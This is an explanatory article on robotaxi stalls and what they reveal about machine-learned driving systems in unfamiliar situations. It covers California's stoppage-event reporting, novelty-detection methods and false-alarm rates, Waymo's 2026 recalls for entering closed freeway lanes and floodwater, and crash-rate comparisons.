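# Robotaxi stalls as evidence about learned systems in unfamiliar situations

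## What a robotaxi stall is and what makes a situation unfamiliar

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi with nobody at the wheel. It stalls when it stands still where traffic needs to move, either because it cannot continue by itself or because its software does not allow it to. Some stalls last less than a minute, while others end only when somebody comes to drive or tow the car away. Sometimes dozens of cars stall in the same part of a city on the same evening. Much of the software in these cars consists of machine-learned models, so stalls can provide public evidence of how such models behave in situations their training did not cover, though how much they show depends on why each car stopped.

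Robotaxi fleets are now large enough for stalls to be a practical concern. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). Among Chinese operators, Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on September 30, according to its third-quarter results (*内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026), and WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July (Huxiu, *小马智行*, 2026). Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had a presence in 30 cities and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometers in the third quarter (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026).

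An observer on the sidewalk can't tell why a robotaxi has stalled. A car stopped in a junction may have met an object unlike anything in its training data, or it may have interpreted the scene correctly and be waiting for a person to confirm this. It may also have lost its data connection or be stuck behind a double-parked truck.

### One car at a dark traffic light

Suppose a Waymo car approaches a junction where the traffic lights have lost power. Its automated driving system has to get it across. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines such a system as the hardware and software that can together perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. Besides steering and controlling speed, this task includes detecting objects and events, responding to them, planning maneuvers and making the vehicle conspicuous to others, as *Towards a Joint Understanding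 of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) sets out.

Engineers have traditionally divided this work into a chain of modules, which *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes in order. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to detect the objects in the scene. At our junction it has to recognize that no lamp in the traffic signal is lit, which is difficult because glare or a tall truck can also hide a lit lamp from a camera. Prediction estimates where the surrounding cars and pedestrians will go next. Those estimates are less reliable than usual at a dark junction, because human drivers there use eye contact and small movements to take turns. Planning computes a path that avoids collisions and obeys traffic law, and control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

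Perception and prediction are usually neural networks trained on recorded driving. Planning has tended to combine learned components that propose or score maneuvers with hand-written rules that limit them, while control is mostly conventional engineering. This distinction matters when interpreting a stall, because a car can stop either when a learned component has low confidence in what it has detected or when a rule requires a stop whenever a certain thing appears, regardless of the learned component's confidence.

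This division is weakening. Tandon and colleagues note that "end-to-end" systems, in which one large model maps sensor data more or less directly to a driving path, have begun to challenge the modular design. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that an end-to-end model must still contain the same capabilities implicitly. But an engineer who wants to know why a car stopped may no longer have a separate perception output to inspect and compare with the plan. Outsiders were already poorly placed to diagnose stops. Tandon and colleagues had to work from news reports, hearings and municipal records when they sorted publicly documented stopping incidents into failures of perception, planning and control.

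Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services in the state, that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They halt, give way to whoever arrived earlier, and then cross. In some cases the car also asks a remote worker to look at the scene and verify that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, which Waymo calls a confirmation check. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) had described the check more broadly, saying that the cars are programmed to request it at dark traffic lights, without limiting this to some cases. Once the car has sent the request, it stays where it is until an answer comes. Waymo says this usually happens promptly. If it does not, the routine stop becomes a stall, even though the car may have perceived the signal correctly from the start.

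The remote worker in this example assists the car but does not drive it. SAE J3016 separates remote assistance from remote driving, and Brettin and colleagues quote both definitions. Remote assistance is "information or advice" from a distant human to a driverless vehicle, given "when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage" (ADS being the automated driving system). Remote driving is "[r]eal-time performance of part or all" of the driving task, which includes braking and steering from a distance. According to Shi and colleagues, assistance can consist of classifying an object, interpreting somebody's hand gesture, or authorizing a maneuver that the vehicle has proposed. In each case, the vehicle's own system takes in the human's input and keeps driving. A confirmation check fits that description, but the SAE definition assumes a situation that the system cannot manage, and a car that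 has correctly identified a dark signal and has a rule for it may be able to manage.

A waiting car also doesn't fit neatly under "minimal risk condition", another term that often comes up with stalls. SAE J3016 defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car at the dark light is still on its trip, waiting in its lane, and will cross as soon as it gets an answer. California's regulations define the minimal risk condition a little differently, as a low-risk state that the vehicle enters automatically when the driving system fails or when a human driver does not respond to a request to take over. The CPUC adds that such a stop is ideally out of traffic but sometimes in an active lane. Brettin and colleagues point out that SAE J3016 gives stopping in lane as an example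 of "failure mitigation", which the standard distinguishes from achieving a minimal risk condition. People relying on different texts can therefore disagree about whether a car blocking a lane has reached a minimal risk condition.

### Three levels of novelty

Every driverless service has an operational design domain, the conditions under which, in the SAE wording, the system "is specifically designed to function". The designers write down these conditions, which include geography, weather, time of day and the kinds of road. A system that reaches the limits of its domain has to stop or get help, and Shi and colleagues describe remote operation as a way to get past these limits in the middle of a trip.

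Whether a situation is out of distribution is a separate question. In machine learning, an input is out of distribution if it is unlike the data developers used to train and test the model. The model's past accuracy is then a poor guide to how it will do, because a test score is an average in which each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the test data. A model that scores 99.9 percent could be wrong every time on a situation that makes up one thousandth of the test, and the score does not measure how the model handles situations the test leaves out.

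A situation can be outside the design domain without being unlike the training data, and the reverse is also possible. A street one block beyond the service area is outside the domain, but it may closely resemble many streets in the perception software's training data. A sofa in the middle of a permitted road on a clear afternoon is inside the domain, yet may be quite unlike the training data. Stalls caused by situations like the sofa are more interesting because they can't be predicted from a map or weather forecast.

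They are also hard to engineer away one by one, because there are many kinds of unfamiliar situation that are each rare but together common, which the field calls the long tail. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported about 51,000 driverless Waymo rides a day in California in September 2026. In a made-up but plausible example, a thousand kinds of odd situation each occur once in a million rides, without overlap. Any one kind then occurs about once every twenty days across the state, but an odd situation of some kind occurs on one ride in a thousand, or about fifty times a day. An engineer who fixed a different kind every week would remove about five percent of them in a year.

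Tandon and colleagues confirm the underlying difficulty, that training data represent rare scenarios poorly. Pony AI told investors in November 2026 that it trains its driving model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model practices in simulated traffic and learns from the results. The company said that only this method can overcome the limits of human driving data and solve long-tail safety. Pony AI was describing its own product, but its statement shows that an operator with thousands of cars still considers the long tail a problem to work on.

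"Unfamiliar" can mean at least three different things. In the simplest case, an object or scene is itself unlike the training data, such as fallen power lines. Tandon and colleagues cite testimony at a California hearing that driverless cars had driven through emergency scenes and into downed wires. Those cars did not stop soon enough, so novelty does not always produce a stall. A car can slow down, stop or send a request when its system detects the novelty. If the novelty goes undetected, the system handles the scene as ordinary and the car may drive on, so a count of stalls will miss the most dangerous cases.

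Familiar elements can also occur in an unfamiliar combination. Green lights are common and police officers at junctions are not unusual, but an officer holding up traffic against a green light is much rarer. The usual rule for a green light doesn't apply in that case, because the officer's instruction overrides the signal. The number of combinations grows far faster than the number of elements. If two things each appear in one scene in a thousand and are independent, they will appear together in one scene in a million. A perception module can therefore label everything in view correctly and with high confidence even when the planner has had little or no preparation for the scene as a whole.

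The last kind of novelty arises only across a fleet, when an unfamiliar number of cars meet a familiar situation at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of a thousand has a one in a thousand chance of meeting a dark traffic light in any given minute. If these encounters are independent, the fleet averages about one a minute, and in practice it will never have a hundred in the same minute. If a power failure then darkens a whole district, each car still sees an input it has a rule for, but many more cars see it at the same time, so many more requests reach the remote workers together. Waymo called the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 a "novel challenge", although its cars had been designed to cross at dark signals.

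Better perception does not by itself remove this fleet-level novelty, because no single car's sensor data contains anything unusual for a better model to find. The problem arises from the whole service, meaning the cars, the rule that makes them wait and the people who answer, so a test drive with one car, or ten, would not reveal it. Such a stall does not prove that a neural network failed to recognize something. It is more than a logistics problem, though, since the designers added the rule that produces the requests so that the car would not rely on its own reading every time.

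### How California counts stalls

The nearest thing to an official measure of stalls is the "stoppage event", from the CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). A stoppage event occurs when a vehicle operating under a CPUC permit stops, cannot proceed without outside assistance, and stays stopped for a specified time. Stopping at a red light, yielding or picking up a passenger does not count. The threshold is 30 seconds for operators' fleet-wide totals and two minutes for reports on individual incidents. Waymo used the two-minute version to describe its stops to the Commission in January 2026. Unless otherwise specified, "stoppage event" here means the two-minute version.

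The clock runs from when the vehicle stops until it moves again, even if the stop began as a routine one. If the car at the dark traffic light gets its answer and moves after twenty seconds, the stop isn't reported. If it moves after forty-five seconds, the stop is added to the fleet total. If it moves after two minutes and ten seconds, the stop becomes an incident with its own entry, which gives the location, whether the car was blocking a lane or an intersection, and whether somebody had to come in person. Outside assistance includes everything from a remote worker's advice to a firefighter moving the car by hand.

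A stall therefore differs slightly from a stoppage event. A car that blocks a bus lane for ninety seconds has stalled, but the stop is too short to count as a stoppage event, which requires two minutes. If a car waits ten minutes at the curb for help without blocking anyone, that is a stoppage event but not a stall.

The definition was a compromise. CPUC staff first proposed in 2023 that operators report every minimal risk condition. Waymo, Zoox and Cruise (then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco) wanted to report only cars that someone had to retrieve manually, arguing that not every minimal risk condition points to a safety problem. San Francisco's transport agencies saw value in a record of every call for remote assistance. The CPUC defined assistance broadly and used the time thresholds to exclude minor events.

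Waymo objected to the second condition, and repeated in its January 2026 filing, that without expert manual review of each event, nobody can always determine with certainty whether the vehicle needed the remote help to proceed. The objection is logically sound, because the record shows that a car stopped, received help and then moved, but not what it would have done without the help. The phrase "cannot proceed" is also ambiguous. It could describe a car whose software has found no safe path, or one whose software has found a safe path but must wait for permission to take it. The difference doesn't matter to other drivers at the junction, but it is most of what matters to anyone trying to learn about the driving system's abilities.

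The objection is a reason to review events, but not to assume that most of the help was unnecessary. The operator has the sensor logs and software to do that review, for instance by replaying the scene in simulation with the permission already granted. Waymo raised a related problem when it warned that its count might include stops caused by ordinary traffic, such as a congested merge or a wait behind another stationary vehicle. The CPUC meant to exclude routine stops, so if Waymo is right, the figures are noisier than the definition suggests.

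A bigger gap is that the Commission wanted the data to help it monitor the causes of stoppage events, but its minimum list of items for an incident report doesn't include the cause. The list covers where the car stood, for how long, whether it had a passenger and how the stop ended, so an unfamiliar object and a dead battery can produce identical entries. Commission staff can add items, and operators can claim confidentiality for what they submit. At a hearing on January 9, 2026, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled in the blackout, citing trade secrets, Axios reported. Three weeks later the company voluntarily disclosed its count of stoppage events, while reserving its confidentiality claims over the same kind of data in its quarterly reports.

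## How a driving system detects an unfamiliar situation, and how it misses one

A car can stop for an unfamiliar situation, or ask for help with it, only if some part of its software registers that something is unusual. One candidate is the confidence that a neural network attaches to its own output, but this figure can be high even for things that were nowhere in the training data. Consider a network that sorts objects into three classes: car, pedestrian and cyclist. It computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, where exp is the exponential function:

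p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3)]

The three probabilities always add up to one, so even a sofa gets its probability divided among car, pedestrian and cyclist. They depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Scores of 10, 2 and 1 give "car" a probability of 99.95 percent. Scores of 3, −5 and −6 give the same probability, although the second object matched every class far more weakly.

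### Methods for flagging novelty

An energy score recovers the information that softmax throws away. It is the negative logarithm of the sum in the denominator:

E = −log [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3)]

The first object has an energy of about −10 and the second about −3. Engineers choose a threshold, and the system flags any object whose energy is above it. This adds almost no computing time, because the network has already produced the raw scores. The method misses a strange object that shares enough features with a known class to get a large score, as a life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van might.

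Density methods compare a new scene with the training data more directly. Engineers run the training scenes through the network and record its internal features, the lists of numbers it computes before it produces an answer. They then estimate how densely the training scenes fill each region of this feature space, and flag a new scene if it falls where there were few or none. However, a large difference in the data can be unimportant for driving, and a small one can be important. Rain on a camera lens alters nearly every pixel but may not change what the car should do. A few cones across a lane alter very few pixels, but the car should no longer use that lane.

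Another approach is to train an ensemble, meaning several networks that do the same job. Engineers might train five on the same recordings from different random starting points. Training pushes all five toward the right answer on scenes like those in the recordings, so they tend to agree there. Nothing pushes them toward the same answer elsewhere, and on an unfamiliar scene they often diverge. A standard formula separates this disagreement from ordinary noise:

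H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + D

H is the entropy, −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which measures in bits how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the possible answers. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the scene. D is the remaining uncertainty, which comes from disagreement between the networks, and engineers treat it as a measure of what the model has not learned.

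The dark traffic light shows the difference. If low sun shines straight into the camera, two networks may each give a 50 percent probability that a lamp is lit. The total uncertainty is one bit, all of it from noise, and D is zero. In an unfamiliar scene, one network might be 99 percent sure that a lamp is lit and the other 99 percent sure that none is. Their average is still 50 percent and the total uncertainty is still one bit, but each network alone has an uncertainty of only 0.08 bits, so D is 0.92. The car can wait for a better view in the glare, but a better view may not help in the unfamiliar scene, where it makes more sense to slow down or ask a person. When the networks predict a position instead of a class, variance replaces entropy, and the total variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their mean predictions.

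Five networks need roughly five times the computing power of one, which is a burden in a car that has to react within a fraction of a second. Networks trained on the same recordings also share the same gaps, which is a more serious weakness. If the recordings contain no closures with widely spaced cones, all five networks may treat a lane closed this way as open, and D will be close to zero.

None of these scores has a natural cut-off. Conformal prediction sets one with a known false-alarm rate. Engineers set aside, say, 999 ordinary scenes not used in training and compute a novelty score for each. For every new scene, the software counts how many of the 999 scored at least as high, adds one and divides by 1,000. It flags the scene if the result is 0.01 or less, which means that at most nine of the stored scenes scored as high. As long as the new scene comes from the same mix of conditions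 as the stored ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most one percent, however crude the underlying score.

This guarantee doesn't limit how many novel scenes the detector misses. If the score were a random number, the procedure would still flag about one percent of ordinary scenes, but it would flag only about one percent of novel ones. The guarantee also stops holding when ordinary conditions change, so scenes that engineers stored in Phoenix in summer don't calibrate a detector for a city with snow.

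A runtime monitor checks the planned path instead of the scene. It is a separate, usually simpler program that tests each proposed path against fixed rules before the car follows it. The path might have to avoid every solid object, stay on a drivable surface, and leave the car room to stop within the stretch of road its sensors can see. A car moving at speed v, with a reaction delay t and a braking rate a, needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. With a delay of half a second and braking of 4 meters per second squared, that is about 49 meters at 40 miles per hour and 120 meters at 65.

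Such a monitor could reject a path through a sofa without a label for sofas, because the lidar returns show that something solid is in the way. But it often relies on the same perception software as the planner, so a rule against entering closed lanes has no effect if that software has not marked the lane as closed.

Operators do not publish their triggers. Outsiders don't know which dark signals prompt Waymo's cars to request a confirmation check, which of the methods above the company uses, or where it sets its thresholds. They also don't know what share of novel scenes a detector catches or what share of ordinary scenes it flags by mistake, and they would need both numbers to judge it.

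### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector that scores very well on those two numbers produces mostly false alarms if novel scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95 percent of novel scenes and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary ones. These figures are invented, although researchers commonly compare detectors at the threshold where they catch 95 percent. In a million scenes, the detector would catch 95 of the 100 novel ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its 10,094 flags would be for novel scenes.

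If the car stopped at every flag, it would make about 105 needless stops for each justified one. Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce needless stops, but then the detector will miss more novel scenes. The table adds two more settings, also invented, one stricter and one more lenient about what counts as ordinary.

| Threshold for raising a flag | Novel scenes caught | Novel scenes missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
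|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (80% caught, 0.1% false alarms) | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Middle (95% caught, 1% false alarms) | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Low (99% caught, 5% false alarms) | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

Moving from the high to the middle threshold catches 15 more novel scenes, with about 600 extra false alarms for each one. Moving from the middle to the low threshold catches only 4 more, with about 10,000 extra false alarms for each one. Whether lowering the threshold is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does and how much a needless stop harms other road users.

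The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as a scene. Software that evaluates its surroundings ten times a second makes 36,000 evaluations an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per evaluation would produce 360 alarms an hour. A practical system therefore can't stop at every alarm. It can wait to see whether an alarm persists over several evaluations, but at freeway speed the car travels about 29 meters in each second of waiting.

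Engineers can also add a second check. If it is as good as the middle detector in the table and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 real flags but only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Nearly half of the remaining flags are then real, but the misses rise from 5 to about 10. Two pieces of software that use the same cameras are unlikely to err independently, because the same fog or glare can mislead both. A confirmation check by a person viewing the scene remotely can be more independent of the software's interpretation, although that person still relies on the car's cameras.

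A third option is to make the first response milder. Slowing down is much less disruptive than stopping, so a car can do it on weaker evidence. But the software then has to decide correctly when slowing down is not enough. In 2026, Waymo's cars made errors of this kind and also failed to recognize some hazards at all.

### Into closed freeway lanes

Waymo's own filings document the clearest public cases of cars that drove on when they should not have. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator to which manufacturers report safety defects, describes the first group. On April 11 and April 19, 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones. According to the filing, the cars "did not recognize" the signs. Road authorities had planned these closures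 in advance. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how its operations tracked and responded to such closures.

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for active construction. A rider who posted a video that week wrote that the car "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" and that police chased it (SFist, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Because Waymo owns all of its cars, such a recall means changing software or operations, without any dealer visits.

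In its filing, Waymo attributes the May entries to the system failing to recognize the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the system did not recognize the zone, it treated a closed lane as an ordinary one, which is what an observer sees when a system fails to detect an unfamiliar situation. If it put another hazard first, perception may have worked and the planner chose badly between two dangers. The filing does not specify which cause applied to each of the seven cars, so only the six Phoenix entries are clear failures of recognition.

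Even the Phoenix cases don't prove that the scenes were out of distribution. Cones and closure signs are common on American roads, so Waymo's training data very probably contain many of them. The arrangement, the speed or the viewing angle may have been unfamiliar, or the network may have made a mistake on a familiar kind of input. The danger to the workers in the closed lane was the same either way, and only someone with the training data and the logs could tell which explanation is right.

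None of the methods above would be certain to catch such an error. A density score would probably not flag a freeway with cones on it. Ensemble members that all learned from the same examples might agree that the gap between two cones was a way through. A monitor would approve the path if the lane was empty and perception had not labeled it closed. For planned closures, the road authority's schedule is more dependable, and an operator can load it into the map before the car sets out.

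Waymo's remedy combined several of these approaches. Its amended filing, which NHTSA received on July 2, describes software that recognizes construction zones better and gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards. The software also slows the car when it detects that it "may be" in a construction zone, which is a mild response to weak evidence. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned zones and gave remote workers more ability to help a car in one. It began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and every driverless vehicle had the new software by June 29.

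Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, all without collisions or injuries. Waymo had updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall report, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days after that update, the three cars of November 9 entered lanes that workers had closed off with cones.

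Eleven entries in forty days is few for the amount of driving. At the September pace of about 51,000 driverless rides a day, Waymo would have given roughly two million rides in California alone over that period. Outsiders can't calculate an error rate per freeway trip because they don't know how many of those rides used a freeway. But a test of a few thousand trips could easily miss an error that occurs eleven times in so much driving.

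A different kind of incident occurred a day after the three November entries. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in this maneuver, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass and the road ahead stays clear for work or an accident. A Waymo car tried to pass, and Rivers writes that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

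The patrol car, its lights and the open shoulder are all familiar, but together they mean that nobody may overtake, even where there is room. Hogan found the maneuver confusing the first time, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A human driver who doesn't know the maneuver can infer what the officer wants. A detector that examines objects one at a time would flag nothing here, and a monitor that checks only for collisions would detect a free path along the shoulder.

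The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for testing and deploying driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from November 11. The ban covers Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The spokesperson cited the traffic break and the three cars that had entered a closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo's cars had entered the zones despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

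Waymo then paused freeway service in the rest of the country. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). To return to California's freeways, the company has to show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In the meantime, it plans to keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car.

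On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a final remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, because Waymo's cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers reports that Waymo had already corrected this with a software update before it filed the recall.

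### On flooded streets

Flooding led to a different error, in which the car detected the hazard but kept going. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. It "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", as Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

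A better novelty detector might not have saved this car, because its system had already classified the water as potentially impassable. The failure came in the next step, the choice between slowing and stopping. Engineers might want a car to slow down first because most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stopped at every puddle would be useless in rain. Cameras and lidar mainly sense the water's surface and give little direct information about its depth. Waymo has not explained how its software makes this choice, but it reported a general defect in which its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect potentially impassable water on higher-speed roads.

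Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it narrowed the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from higher-speed roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. The cars therefore depend less on recognizing deep water and responding correctly, and more on somebody predicting where the water will be. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA said that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

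A storm flooded streets in San Francisco on November 18, and several Waymo cars that could not get through caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). One car blocked the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets. Another was out of action at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It paused the service at about 11 a.m.

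The two cars may have stopped for opposite reasons, though both stops would look the same to a driver stuck behind them. The car at Oak and Cole may have detected the water and refused to enter it, which the San Antonio car did not do. The car at Bayshore may have driven into water that disabled it, or it may have stopped at the edge and then failed for another reason. The public accounts do not establish why either car stopped.

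### What a count of stalls leaves out

When a car stops by itself in front of something unfamiliar, its software has usually raised a flag and the car has acted on it. The flag may still have been false, as most were in the example above. The Phoenix cars never stopped at the closure signs, so their entry into the construction zones would not have appeared in any count of stalls. A car that drives into deep water eventually stops too, but because of an error rather than caution. Lost connections and empty batteries also stop cars without any judgment about the scene.

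A rough calculation shows that misses can double with almost no change in the number of stops. Assuming the middle threshold from the table and a stop for every flag, doubling the number of novel scenes from 100 to 200 per million doubles the misses from 5 to 10. Total stops rise only from 10,094 to 10,188, or by less than 1 percent, because nearly all of them are false alarms. A regulator who watched only the stops would probably not notice the increase in misses.

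The number of stalls can fall even when the system is missing more unfamiliar situations. If an operator switches from the middle to the high threshold, stops fall by almost 90 percent while misses rise from 5 to 20. A better detector could also reduce stops, but it would reduce misses too. An outsider who sees stalls fall cannot tell which change happened without separate information about misses.

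Finding misses requires a record other than the car's own flags, because a car raises no flag when it misses a situation. For planned roadworks, an operator can compare the routes its cars drove with the authorities' closure schedules and find every car that drove on a closed road. It could do something similar with flood gauges or reports of closed streets. No such schedule exists for a traffic break, which the police may begin within minutes of an accident. The public could watch the one on Highway 280 because another driver happened to film it.

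## Stopping as the fallback: what it prevents and what it costs

When a robotaxi's software flags a problem, the car needs a prepared response, which engineers call a fallback. There are roughly four. The car can keep driving but slow down and leave more room, ask a remote worker for help (usually while it waits), pull over to the curb or shoulder, or stop in its lane.

Each successive fallback generally demands less of the driving system and more of everyone else. To continue, the car needs a nearly complete and correct picture of the scene. To ask for help, it needs a data connection and a person who is free to answer. To pull over, it has to find a space and reach it without hitting a cyclist. To stop in its lane, it needs little more than brakes and some idea of what is behind it, so this option remains when most others have failed.

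The physical case for slowing down is strong. A car's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so halving the speed removes three quarters of the energy the car can bring into a crash. Slowing from 25 to 5 miles per hour removes 96 percent.

Stopping also gains time. A car moving at 25 miles per hour covers about 11 meters a second, so if a remote worker took ten seconds to study the scene, the car would travel about 110 meters before getting an answer. A stopped car can wait for a better view or a second opinion.

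But stopping doesn't remove all the danger, because the severity of a collision depends on the difference in speed between the vehicles. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that this makes a stop on a highway riskier than one on a city street. But several of the researchers on Brettin and colleagues' paper had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following, and they judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions.

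### The crash record

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. The company's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82 percent rarer, and those with a serious injury or death were 95 percent rarer.

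Waymo compares crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA against police-reported human crashes and estimated miles driven in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes not reported to police.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reached a similar result by a different method. The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, read operators' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. The mileage came from Waymo, the only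 operator that publishes enough of it.

Both comparisons measure the whole service, so neither can isolate what the fallback contributes. A Waymo car has no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone, is designed to keep to the speed limit, and stops when its software is uncertain. To separate the effect of those stops, researchers would need a group of Waymo cars that drove the same streets with the same software but a different fallback, and the published data contain no such group. An operator could approximate one by replaying recorded stops in simulation with the fallback switched off and counting the crashes that followed.

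If stopping made these cars a hazard, we would expect to see it first in rear-end crashes. Waymo's improvement over the human benchmark is smaller there, with 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes, compared with 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. As a result, rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of the benchmark's.

Teoh and colleagues separated crashes in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle from those in which another vehicle hit it. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's rate of hitting the other vehicle was 91 percent lower than the human rate, and its rate of being struck from behind was 40 percent lower. The second estimate is based on 13 crashes, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher. These results show no sign that drivers hit Waymo cars from behind more often than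 they hit other cars, but needless stops could still be causing some rear-end crashes and making the reduction smaller than it would otherwise be.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares how often driverless and human-driven vehicles were stationary when they collided. In sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, the driverless vehicle was stationary in 65 percent of cases, against 6 percent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. Where one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42 and 5 percent. In rear-end crashes, the difference disappeared or reversed, at 52 and 65 percent.

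These figures fit two explanations. The driverless vehicle may have detected the coming collision and braked to a halt, which made the crash milder, or it may already have been stopped in an awkward place when another driver misjudged the gap. Jang used a language model to sort the crashes by type, and its labels matched NHTSA's coded fields in only about three quarters of the cases that could be checked, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

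As Waymo points out, its crash totals include collisions with a Waymo car that has stopped in the road. But they exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data would not count it as a crashed vehicle either. The comparison therefore leaves out a crash in which a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist. It also leaves out delays to ambulances, however much harm they cause.

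### A rule for when to stop

A simple rule shows how these costs should affect the choice. Let q be the chance that the car's reading of the scene is wrong, H the harm if it proceeds on a wrong reading, and S the cost of stopping. Proceeding has an expected harm of q times H, so the car should proceed when

qH < S

and stop when qH is larger. Put differently, it should proceed only if q is below S/H.

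To compare injuries with delays, we can measure both in points, where one point is the value of one minute of one person's time. Suppose that proceeding wrongly does 100,000 points of harm on average, counting many scrapes and a few serious injuries. This number and the ones that follow are invented, but the conclusion depends only on their rough proportions.

A lone car on a quiet street at night has one passenger and no traffic behind it. Stopping for two minutes causes 2 points of harm. If the car has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading the situation, proceeding has an expected harm of 100 points, so the car should stop.

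Now suppose the car is blocking an ambulance, and the delay has a 1 percent chance of doing 100,000 points of harm to the patient. The expected harm of staying, S, is then 1,000 points. An emergency scene is confusing, so let q be five times higher than before, at one in 200. Moving out of the way then has an expected harm of 500 points, half that of staying.

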